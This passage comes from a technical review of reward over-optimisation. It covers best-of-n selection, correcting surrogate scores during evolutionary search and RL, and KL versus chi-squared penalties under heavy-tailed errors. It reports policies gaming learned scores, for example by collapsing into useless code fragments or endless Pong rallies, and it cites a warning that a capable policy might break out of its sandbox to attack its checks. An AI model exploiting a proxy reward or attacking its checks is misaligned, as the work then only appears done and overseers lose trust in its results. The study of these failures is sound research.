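To use the rule, an engineer has to know the error spread. An ensemble's disagreement can understate that spread because its models share mistakes, and in the robot tasks it did so by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose therefore estimate the spread from a reference evaluation that ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. With this estimate, the rule was the safest fix they tested, but not the best on every task.

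### What caution costs

A rule that prepares for the worst errors gives up gains when the errors are milder. In the Gaussian example, where half of the winner's score was error, the score has a spread of 1.41 and the error a spread of 1. With a very large number of candidates, Bakshi and Bose's rule would stop at an average true value of about 0.74, while best-of-100 with the same score reached 1.77. The rule allows for errors that fall mainly on the highest scorers, but in this example the errors are independent of true value. In Bakshi and Bose's window-opening task, where hard search helped, the calibrated rule also gave up some of the gain.

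Another possible drawback of caution is that it only postpones the exploitation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training on recorded comparisons made exploitation worse in later training with a learned score. They used DPO to train three copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons, with penalty strengths of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, from least to most cautious. They then trained each copy further with the mean score of a three-model ensemble and used accuracy on school maths problems as the true value. Their measure of damage rose with the penalty strength used in the DPO training, from 31 to 43 to 146.

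These figures are weak evidence. Three results would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The penalties in the two stages also became stronger together, so the study can't separate their effects.

The measure of damage is a bigger problem. It divides the learned score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up the difference over the run wherever it is positive. But a score trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point, so dividing by its starting value gives an arbitrary number, which becomes enormous if that value is near zero. In the run with the weakest penalty, the difference fell to about −3 million. It was also negative for most of training, so by this measure the learned score usually did worse than accuracy, the opposite of what exploitation would produce.

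Sahoo and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the results either. They argue that a strong penalty makes a policy's answers less varied and pushes them away from the scoring models' training data. But the proof in their appendix shows that a stronger penalty makes answers more varied, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three copies. The most cautious copy also gave answers closer to the training data than the other two did.

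The study also provides little evidence about discounting doubtful scores, because the ensemble's disagreement did not lower a score in any of the runs. A policy that stays close to its starting point in one stage of training may still exploit a different score in the next. Showing that staying close in the first stage makes this exploitation worse would require repeated runs with the second penalty held fixed.

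## The view that the score should be checked and corrected as the search moves

Stopping early and discounting doubtful scores leave the learned score unchanged, so among the four drawer plans, plan D still gets more weight than plan C. Running plan D once would show that its true value is 1, not 3. With that score corrected, plan C, the best plan, ranks first, and even the hardest search picks it.

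A score is most accurate near its training data, and a search moves away from those data. Many engineers therefore blame the damage on freezing the score. They check some candidates during the search by measuring their true values, then retrain the score on the results. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats search with a frozen score as the special case with no budget for checks, and names false optima as the main weakness of such a search.

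### Evolution that settles on a false optimum

Engineers had this problem with evolutionary searches long before it appeared in chatbots. Simulating the airflow around one turbine blade can take hours, and an evolutionary search must evaluate many blades, so engineers trained neural networks to predict the simulation's result. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff studied such searches in *On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (2000) and *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions* (2002), and found that the search converges on the wrong answer if the network has a false optimum.

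*Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), a patent application for the method, describes experiments in which a search tries to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. One function was the two-dimensional Ackley function, a bumpy surface with its minimum at the origin. Jin and Sendhoff trained a network on 600 points from one earlier evolutionary run, to imitate an engineer who has data only from past attempts. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the search ended there. On a second function, the network's lowest point lay where the true values were very high.

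Adding 150 random training points removed the false minima from both functions. In 12 dimensions, adding 450 random points to 1,000 others did not remove them, although the network fitted its training data well. Splitting each variable's range in half gives four regions in two dimensions but 4,096 in twelve, so 450 random points leave most regions empty.

Jin and his co-authors proposed two remedies. In the first, the search checks some of the individuals in every generation:

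1. Three parents produce 12 offspring, and the network scores them all.
2. The true function evaluates some of the offspring, either random ones or those with the best scores. These true values replace the network's scores.
3. The best three of the 12 become the next parents.
4. The network retrains on the new true values before the next generation.

The second remedy checks every individual in some generations and none in the others. It suits engineers with many computers, who can run a whole generation of simulations at once.

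On the 12-dimensional Ackley function, a search that checked random offspring without retraining converged correctly only if it checked at least nine of the 12 offspring in each generation. Checking the best-scoring offspring worked much better, because an overrated offspring does harm only if it becomes a parent, and parents come from the top of the ranking. With retraining, two checks per generation were enough to make the final score accurate, but finding a good solution took about six.

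Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, report that evolution consistently converged correctly in early experiments when more than half of all evaluations used the true function. In later experiments, it usually converged correctly when a clustering algorithm chose only 30% of the individuals for evaluation with the true function. They explain that some true evaluations are necessary because random noise in a measurement averages out over repeated measurements, whereas a learned score gives the same wrong answer every time.

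### How often to check

The score's accuracy changes as the search moves, so a fixed rate of checking is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Jin writes in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a fixed rate can also make the search oscillate strongly when the errors are large.

Jin and Sendhoff's solution ties the rate to the error. They divide the search into short cycles of generations. At the end of each cycle, they compare the network's scores with the true values from that cycle's checks, and set

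checked generations in the next cycle = minimum + (error / largest allowed error) × (maximum − minimum)

with the second term rounded down. Suppose a cycle has six generations, of which the search must check at least one and at most five. If the error is 60% of the largest allowed, the second term is 2.4, which rounds down to 2, so the next cycle checks three generations. If retraining then cuts the error to 20%, the term is 0.8, which rounds down to 0, and the following cycle checks only one.

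This error describes the score only near the current population. That is enough if the search moves in small steps, but cycles have to be short. Each cycle usually includes at least one new measurement. Retraining also gives more weight to points in the region where the search is likely to go next.

Jin and Sendhoff applied the method to a turbine blade. The search ran for 185 generations using 874 airflow simulations, enough for only about 73 generations without a network. The designs found with and without the network were about equally good, with pressure losses of 0.110 and 0.113 respectively. Because the search with the network had levelled off by about generation 120, they estimated that the network saved over 30% of the computing time, which is useful but much less than a frozen score would appear to save.

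Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four rules for choosing which candidates to check. Preselection, the most stable, produces 24 offspring, uses the network to pick the 12 most promising, evaluates those with the true function and takes parents only from them. A false optimum can therefore waste checks, but it can't produce a parent with an inflated score. On a 10-dimensional Ackley function, preselection beat evolution without a network in almost all of 20 runs, while the other rules' results varied widely. On another function, none of the four rules improved significantly on plain evolution.

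### Labels from people during training

The same loop works when the true value is a human preference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour while it was still training, so the comparisons covered the policy's current behaviour. Gathering all the labels at the start worked poorly. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies, because the early labels had captured only part of the true reward.

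Engineers can treat a robot planner in the same way, by labelling the trajectories that it proposes.

### An evaluator that evolves with the search

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) begin *Janus* with an example of a frozen score failing. They trained a model on variants close to a natural green fluorescent protein to predict how brightly a variant glows, then used it to guide a search over a wider range of variants. The predicted scores of the selected variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

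Janus is a system for problems in which a language model writes programs that each take a long time to test. The language model also writes evaluators, which are programs that predict how well the first set will do. Janus uses each new test result to fit the evaluators' parameters, and the language model regularly rewrites the evaluators' code. For a battery-charging task, a rewritten evaluator included the cell's peak temperature and its distance from the voltage limit, neither of which was in the starting version.

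Janus rates an evaluator mainly by whether its top few picks include the best programs tested so far, and much less by how well it ranks the rest. Several evaluators score each new program, and those whose picks succeed get more weight in scoring similar programs. As in preselection, only a program with a real result can become a parent. Janus also sends some programs to the real test without ranking them first, which can reveal good programs that every evaluator underrates.

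Liu and colleagues used the protein only to illustrate the problem, so it is not known whether Janus would have prevented the fall in fluorescence. They tested Janus on five other design tasks, with three runs each. The baseline was the same search with every program tested for real. The table shows how many real tests each method needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Real tests only | Janus |
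|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a computer network | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving is 59.1%. This shows that a constantly corrected score can be better than no score, but it doesn't compare a corrected score with a frozen one, because the baseline had neither. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing correction when they stopped the evaluators from evolving. The final improvement over the starting program then fell from 656% to 430% on the light-splitting task and from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task.

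The evaluators improved partly because their programs changed, not just because they had more data. Liu and colleagues fitted the original and the evolved evaluators to the same results and had both rank 40 later programs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top three, the evolved evaluator scored 0.92 on the light-splitting task and the original scored 0.61. So the original program could not represent some of what mattered, however well its parameters were fitted.

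### Choosing what to check

Janus and preselection check candidates that look promising. *Online Surrogate Repair* (Feng, Torr and Andreis, 2026) examines more closely which checks help most. Its language-model agent proposes designs for 200 rounds and sees only a learned score. Every proposal goes into an archive. At 32 evenly spaced rounds, a separate rule picks one archived design, the true function evaluates it, and the scoring model uses the result from then on.

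The rule that did best in the full search was expected improvement, which dates from the 1970s. The scoring model has to give a range of possible values for each design, not just one number. The rule then averages how far the design would exceed the best value measured so far, counting zero whenever it would fall short:

expected improvement = average of max(value − best measured value, 0)

Suppose the best measured value is 10, and the model considers two values equally likely for each of three designs.

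| Design | Possible values | Average | Spread | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 11 | 10.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 or 14 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |

A rule that checks the top prediction would pick A, and one that checks the most uncertain design would pick C. Expected improvement picks B. If B is worth 14, the search has found a much better design. If B is worth 6, the check has removed a false optimum that the search might have moved toward. Checking C would make the model more accurate only about a design that cannot be the best.

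Feng and colleagues first compared the rules without an agent, on 40 artificial problems, giving each rule 32 checks. They measured how far the score's top-ranked design fell short of the best possible design, as a share of the problem's range of values. Checking the most uncertain designs reduced the model's average error more than choosing checks by expected improvement did. But it left the false optima in place and reduced the shortfall by only 0.06, compared with 0.41 for expected improvement.

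They then ran the full search with the agent on 20 new problems:

| Checks | Which designs, and when | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.143 |
| 32 | Highest expected improvement, all before the search | 0.098 |
| 32 | Highest predicted value, during the search | 0.098 |
| 32 | Highest expected improvement, during the search | 0.055 |
| 200 | The agent's own choice in every round | 0.076 |
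| 200 | Highest expected improvement in every round | 0.028 |

Both the timing of the checks and which designs were checked mattered. Checking during the search had no advantage over checking beforehand if the checks went to whatever the model ranked highest. Feng and colleagues explain that this rule removes false optima only one at a time. The 32 well-chosen checks did better than 200 checks of the agent's own choices, though with 20 problems the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. When Feng and colleagues added noise to the true values, the lead of correction during the search over correction beforehand shrank from 44% to 19%.

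A second test was a search for stable crystals in 30 chemical systems. With 32 checks spread over 300 rounds, the method found as many new materials as a search that checked every round had found after six to seven times as many checks. In a smaller version with ten checks, expected improvement scored 128 on a measure of the best material's quality, compared with 79 for a frozen score and 78 for regular checks of the agent's current proposal.

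These results are less conclusive about real materials than about search. The "true" values came from another learned model, chosen because it is more accurate than the one guiding the search. The counts of new materials also include proposals that the more accurate model confirmed only after the search, and a laboratory would have to pay to test those too.

### Controllers for a water network

Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, corrected a model of the world instead of a score. They evolved small neural networks as controllers that decide how much chlorine to inject at five points in a water pipe system. EPANET, a standard simulator, predicts the effects accurately but is too slow to test every controller, so they trained a larger neural network to imitate it. This network predicts chlorine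 levels and flows five minutes ahead, and feeding its predictions back in extends the forecast. A fixed formula then turns the forecast into scores for cost, safety limits, evenness and steadiness.

The first training data came from random injections. After each round of evolution, Monsia and colleagues ran the best controllers in EPANET, added the results to the training data and retrained the imitation of EPANET. After the first retraining, evolution produced a new group of controllers that kept chlorine within its limits better than any before. In the final test, on three days of simulated operation, the chosen controller prevented infection about as well as a constant high dose, while using less than half the chlorine and breaking the limits 45% less.

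This is weaker evidence for retraining than it looks, because Monsia and colleagues compare controllers from before and after the retraining, and the later ones had also evolved for longer. An equally long search with the original imitation might have found some of the later controllers.

### Steering by an exact check alone

If checks are easy enough to run, a search doesn't need a learned score. This is common in programming, where running a program shows what it does, and in formal mathematics, where software can verify a proof.

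*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, September 2026) reports a direct comparison on 60 tasks, each of which hid a short program of four simple arithmetic steps. A candidate program's true value was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. The learned score came from a simple statistical model based on which steps a candidate contained and which steps were next to each other. For each task, the model had learned from 1,000 random programs with known true values.

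A random candidate had an average true value of 0.08. When Reddy M and Karmakar ran every candidate and kept the best, the average rose steadily with the number of candidates, n, to 0.83 at n = 2,048. When they kept the candidate with the highest learned score, its true value peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, while its learned score kept rising.

The learned score was deliberately crude, and the fall did not recur in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. In that version, a similar score levelled off at about 0.19, and a stronger one was still improving at n = 4,096, where it reached 0.36. Language models that judged code without running it also chose fairly well. With 32 candidates for each programming problem, the programs a weaker judge chose had 73% of the true value of those chosen by running the tests, and a stronger judge's had 82%. An exact check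 did better than a learned score in every case.

Whether the exact check is worth the compute depends on how closely the score tracks true value. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between the two is 0.71, so selecting by the learned score achieved 71% of the possible gain. With that score, it takes about 42 candidates to match the best of ten selected by an exact check. If scoring takes no compute, the exact check uses less compute overall as long as one check takes less than about three times as much as producing a candidate. At a correlation of 0.5, matching the exact check takes about 570 candidates, and the limit rises to about 56 times.

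Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a simple formula for very large n, in which the learned score needs n^(1/correlation²) candidates. The formula gives 100 and 10,000 in these two cases, so it greatly overstates the penalty at ordinary values of n, as they found in their own tests. The calculation also assumes normally distributed errors. If errors are rare but very large, adding more candidates might never be enough.

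### What checking costs

Many true evaluations take far more than 56 times as long as producing a candidate. Liu and colleagues report that testing a battery for 100 charging cycles takes about four days, and that simulating five seconds of traffic in a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. At 11 hours each, running 2,048 network simulations one after another would take two and a half years, so such checks are too slow to guide a search on their own.

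Defenders of checking reply that the search can rely mostly on the learned score if the checks are made where they are most useful. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this by counting labels instead of running time. In their small programming tasks, 150 labels on programs that the score had selected improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs. In the larger version, 300 labels on selected programs improved it more than 3,000 labels on random ones.

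They also tried it in reinforcement learning, where a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write short Python programs over 400 updates. The four runs differed only in the source of the reward. In two of them, they retrained the scoring model every 25 updates on new labels for 10% of the latest programs. The labels came from running the tests in one run and from a language model's estimates in the other. The true values in the table come from running the tests.

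| Source of the reward | Final learned score | Final true value | Highest true value during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Score retrained on a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Score retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | – | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen score, the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words). Retraining the score on test results kept 86% of the true value achieved with the exact reward and used about a tenth as many test runs.

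There was only one run of each kind, so the exact differences mean little. Even the policy that trained on the tests finished well below its highest value. Errors in a learned score can't explain that decline, so they may not explain all of the decline in the other runs either. Some of the decline may be an illusion, because the highest of many noisy averages is usually a lucky one, but such luck can't explain a fall from 0.617 to 0.063.

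### When no exact check exists

Designers cannot run a legal brief or a clinical note, as they can a program, to see if it works, so they have to correct the score with something fallible, such as a physician's opinion or a stronger model's judgement. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the language model's estimates were off by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the score on them still prevented much of the damage, which suggests that a fallible check can be useful. But the result was worse than with retraining on test results, and the policy again drifted towards very short programs.

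An exact check can also measure the wrong thing, since a program that passes eight tests may fail a ninth. This made no difference in the comparison above, which defined true value as passing the tests, but a company's customers care about more than whether its programs pass their tests. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that a capable policy might also attack the checking system, for instance by breaking out of the isolated environment where its programs run, though none of the programs in their experiments did so. Finally, once a check is used in the search, it is no longer an independent measure of the result.

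### New errors after retraining

Retraining corrects the score where someone has checked it, and the search then moves to the next place where the score is too high. How long this continues depends on how much each check also corrects the scores of other designs. Suppose 100 overrated designs outrank the best one. If correcting one of them doesn't change the scores of the others, a search that always checks its top choice needs 100 checks to reach the best design. If the overrated designs share a feature that the model can detect, a few checks may correct them all.

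How a model learns from its checks therefore matters as much as the number of checks. Reddy M and Karmakar tried three ways of correcting a language model that judged code. Showing it a list of its past mistakes increased its average error on the programs it selected from 0.35 to 0.40. Training a separate model to predict the test results from the judge's score and features of the code reduced the error to 0.15. Rescaling the judge's scores to match the test results made them more accurate on average but couldn't change which program ranked first. It also made the worst overestimates larger, because the judge's scores were usually too low and rescaling raised them, including those that were already too high.

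Retraining may create errors as well as remove them. In the water network, the retrained imitation predicted chlorine levels that varied much more smoothly than in the simulator. Monsia and colleagues consider the smoothness helpful because it encouraged controllers to inject chlorine steadily. It could equally be a new error, because smooth predictions would keep the search from detecting fluctuations.

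A search that adjusts how often it checks the score needs some sign that errors are growing. Jin and Sendhoff's rule uses the error among recent checks, which may not be a reliable sign. In Reddy M and Karmakar's reinforcement learning run, that error had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the gap between learned score and true value over 15 retrainings, although they had predicted that the two would rise and fall together. Retraining kept the policy from collapsing, but an engineer could not have told from the measured error when the gap was largest.

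Checking the candidates that score highest in the search doesn't always produce the most useful labels, either. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained one score to cover hundreds of different Python problems, 720 labels on random programs gave a slightly better score than 720 labels on selected ones. They ruled out the explanations that the score was too poor to select informative programs and that the selected programs were too alike. They now suspect that labels from the selected region make the score more accurate there but worse at ranking programs elsewhere, but they haven't tested this yet.

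## Whether staying close to the starting policy limits the loss

The usual safeguard in chatbot training has long been to limit the KL distance between the new policy and the starting one. Unlike correcting the score, this requires no new measurements of true value. Researchers disagree about whether this limit protects true value, and the answer depends largely on how common very large score errors are.

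### Normally distributed errors

A learned score is true value plus error, so a search that raises the average score can't lower the average true value by more than it raises the average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for true values also applies to the errors:

rise in average error ≤ √(2 × KL distance)

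The average error can rise by at most 0.2 at a KL distance of 0.02 nats, and by at most 4.5 at 10 nats, which is about the distance of best-of-60,000 sampling. With errors like these, a cap on KL distance also caps the loss.

### A case where very large errors are more common

Now suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for any t above 1. One output in 100 has an error above 10, and one in a trillion has an error above a million. A new policy moves a probability of 0.001 onto the outputs with errors above a million and scales down the rest evenly. The average error rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. If these outputs are about as good as the others, the average score rises by the same amount. The KL distance is

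0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197

or about 0.02 nats, the distance at which normal errors allowed a rise of only 0.2.

The policy can get the same gain at an even shorter distance by using rarer outputs:

| Errors above | Starting probability | New probability | Rise in average error, at least about | KL distance (nats) | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
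| 10 thousand | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 1 million |

The errors are a thousand times larger in the third row than in the second, so a thousandth of the probability is enough. The logarithm of the increase in probability grows only from 21 to 28, so the KL distance shrinks almost a thousandfold. The chi-squared distance uses the square of the increase rather than its logarithm, and it stays at a million.

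True value need not change much in the second row. If true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their average can move by at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats, however the errors are distributed. A very tight cap therefore prevents a large loss, but the score's rise of 1,000 doesn't show whether the policy improved.

With a looser cap of 10 nats, the policy could produce outputs with errors above a million 39% of the time. If those outputs are worthless, it loses more than a third of its true value. A penalty on distance can allow a larger loss than a cap. At a temperature of 1, the penalty subtracts one point of score for each nat. Moving all the probability onto the outputs with errors above a million takes 27.6 nats, so it subtracts 27.6 points and adds more than a million.

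### What the theorems assume

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens with any heavy-tailed score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. The 1/t² tail is heavy, unlike the normal distribution's. Specifically, they prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit exceeds the target. The proof uses the same construction as the table. The result applies to chatbots because a language model builds a text one token at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text.

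The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. If true value is light-tailed, then as the KL limit shrinks to zero, these policies end up no better than the starting policy, however high their scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that the policies don't improve on the starting policy. They also point out that a real training run may never find such policies.

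For light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, they reach the opposite conclusion. As the KL penalty weakens, the average true value of the best policy rises without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. Exponential weighting shows why, because the weight splits into two factors:

exp((true value + error) / temperature) = exp(true value / temperature) × exp(error / temperature)

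If error and true value are independent, the second factor doesn't affect which true values the search favours. At any temperature, the search then improves true value exactly as much as it would with an error-free score. The errors only increase the KL distance from the starting policy.

This second theorem needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. Suppose true values are standard normal and the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), which counts as light-tailed. The average true value under the best policy is 1 divided by the temperature, so it approaches 1 as the temperature falls to 1. At a temperature of 1 or below, there is no best policy, because moving probability to ever larger errors always improves the objective. The average true value can rise without limit only if the error tail falls faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does.

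Independence is the less realistic assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard normal true values. The score is exact for every output except those with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Nevertheless, the highest scores come almost entirely from the mediocre outputs, because only their scores contain errors. As the selection gets stricter, the average true value tends to 1 instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs the search still favours the better ones.)

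Small errors can also depend on true value, as in Gans's three-answer example. The average true value there peaks at a KL distance of about 0.6 nats and drops below its starting level at about 1.1. A cap of 1 nat would have prevented a net loss there, but the scores alone are not enough to determine where to put the cap.

Heavy tails in the score are not always a bad sign, since true value can have a heavy tail too. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), earlier results show that strong selection stays useful when true value has a heavier tail than the error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for problems with checkable answers, best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail.

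Engineers can remove a heavy tail by clipping the score to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping has a drawback when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent's clipped reward would not change as gains or losses grew beyond the limits of the range.

### The tails of real scores

Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores from two scoring models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, and so did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was harder to classify.

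A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, and the outputs that caused the damage in the example above had a probability of one in a trillion. So the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the chatbot and would score only about 0.02 higher on average. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

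These measurements are of scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the errors would show up in the score unless a heavy tail in true value cancelled it out. But Gao and colleagues still found over-optimisation in their experiments, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on true value.

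More recent measurements don't settle the matter. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of one scoring model's scores separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they first scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and by their definition a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum. The result shows that prompts differ a lot, but not how common enormous errors are.

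Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that scores from common open scoring models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data. They had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments. The available evidence therefore supports relying on a KL cap, at least for chatbots near their starting policy, but it is weak evidence about the rare outputs that matter most.

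### What a chi-squared limit adds

Bakshi and Bose's inequality limits the rise in average error to the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the chi-squared distance. The limit requires only that the errors have finite variance. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the standard deviation is 0.87, so the average error can rise by at most 0.87 at a chi-squared distance of 1. A KL cap gives no limit for these errors because their tail is heavy.

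Errors with a 1/t² tail have infinite variance, so even a cap on chi-squared distance sets no fixed limit on how far the average error can rise. The cap still helps a great deal if the errors have some maximum size. At a chi-squared distance of 1, the average error can rise by at most about 4.9 if no error exceeds a million, and by at most about 7.2 if none exceeds a trillion. Every policy at that distance is also within 0.69 nats of the starting policy in KL divergence, but a KL cap of 0.69 nats would allow a rise of more than 20,000 with errors of up to a million.

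*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO takes an output's score to be the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add the ratio itself to the logarithm before multiplying by the temperature. For an output to become 100 times as likely, its score must exceed that of an output whose probability stays the same by 4.6 times the temperature under DPO, and by 103.6 times the temperature with the added ratio.

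They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most a constant times

√((1 + chi-squared distance of the other policy) / number of comparisons)

if the engineer sets the penalty correctly. (The paper defines chi-squared as half the usual quantity, so its own formula doubles it.) The policy can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, including the starting policy. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee, because its shortfall can depend on the worst-covered policy that it might have learned. The proof assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true values lie in a bounded range. The constant also grows exponentially with that range, so the guarantee can be very loose in practice.

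One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A safe answer has a true value of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a starting probability of 0.0005; one has a true value of 1 and the other 0. All remaining answers have a true value of 0. Because neither rare answer appears in the data, the learned score may swap their values. Before any search, the average true value is about 0.25. The table gives this average after exponential weighting, which corresponds to a KL penalty, and after straight-line weighting, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty.

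| Temperature | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.497 |

At a temperature of 0.05, exponential weighting puts 96% of the probability on the worthless answer, while straight-line weighting puts 0.6% on it. But below a temperature of 0.00025, a chi-squared penalty also puts all the probability on the worthless answer.

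Huang, Zhan and colleagues also trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline.

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared version did much better with a weak penalty or long training. Part of the reason is that the same penalty setting has a stronger effect in the chi-squared version, and that version also stayed closer to the starting policy in KL distance. The experiment shows that a bad setting does less harm with the chi-squared penalty, but not that the penalty improves the best achievable policy.

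### Distance over many steps

A chatbot's answer counts as a single action, but a controller acts repeatedly, so small changes to each action can add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan describe a simulated insulin pump whose score includes the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses actions close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two policies by comparing how often each reaches a given situation and takes a given action there.

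Using the chi-squared version of this distance, they prove that

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared distance)) / r

where r is the correlation between score and true value under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared distance of 1, the square root is 0.6. A score gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a score gain of 0.5 could hide a loss of 0.125. The guarantee puts no limit on how large individual errors can be. It does require a positive r, and engineers can't calculate the bound without estimating r from some true values.

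Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The table shows the median true reward in three of them, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, so the values closest to zero are best for traffic and glucose.

| Policy | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
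| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, including the situations in the penalty mattered far more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. For the chatbot, including them makes no difference, and chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. These results support staying close to the starting policy but are only slight evidence for preferring chi-squared.

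The difference should be larger when the score has a heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising a scoring model's outputs to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which exaggerates the extremes without changing the ranking. Best-of-n would still pick the same answers, but the change matters in reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the score. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they used a stronger scoring model to supply the true values. True value rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with penalties from the Rényi family, such as the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared distance.

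Zhang and colleagues multiplied every penalty by the same constant. For any given policy, the Rényi distances they used are at least as large as the KL distance, so the runs with Rényi penalties may have done better only because their penalty was stronger. A fair comparison would require tuning the strength of each penalty separately.

Hsu and colleagues found that the stricter limit can also reduce gains in true value. As they increased the number of sampled answers to 1,024, best-of-n and exponential weighting often ended up lowering true value, while the gains from straight-line weights stopped early. A method that chose between exponential and straight-line weights for each prompt, based on the estimated tail, reached higher true values than straight-line weights alone.

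### When the starting policy already favours overrated outputs

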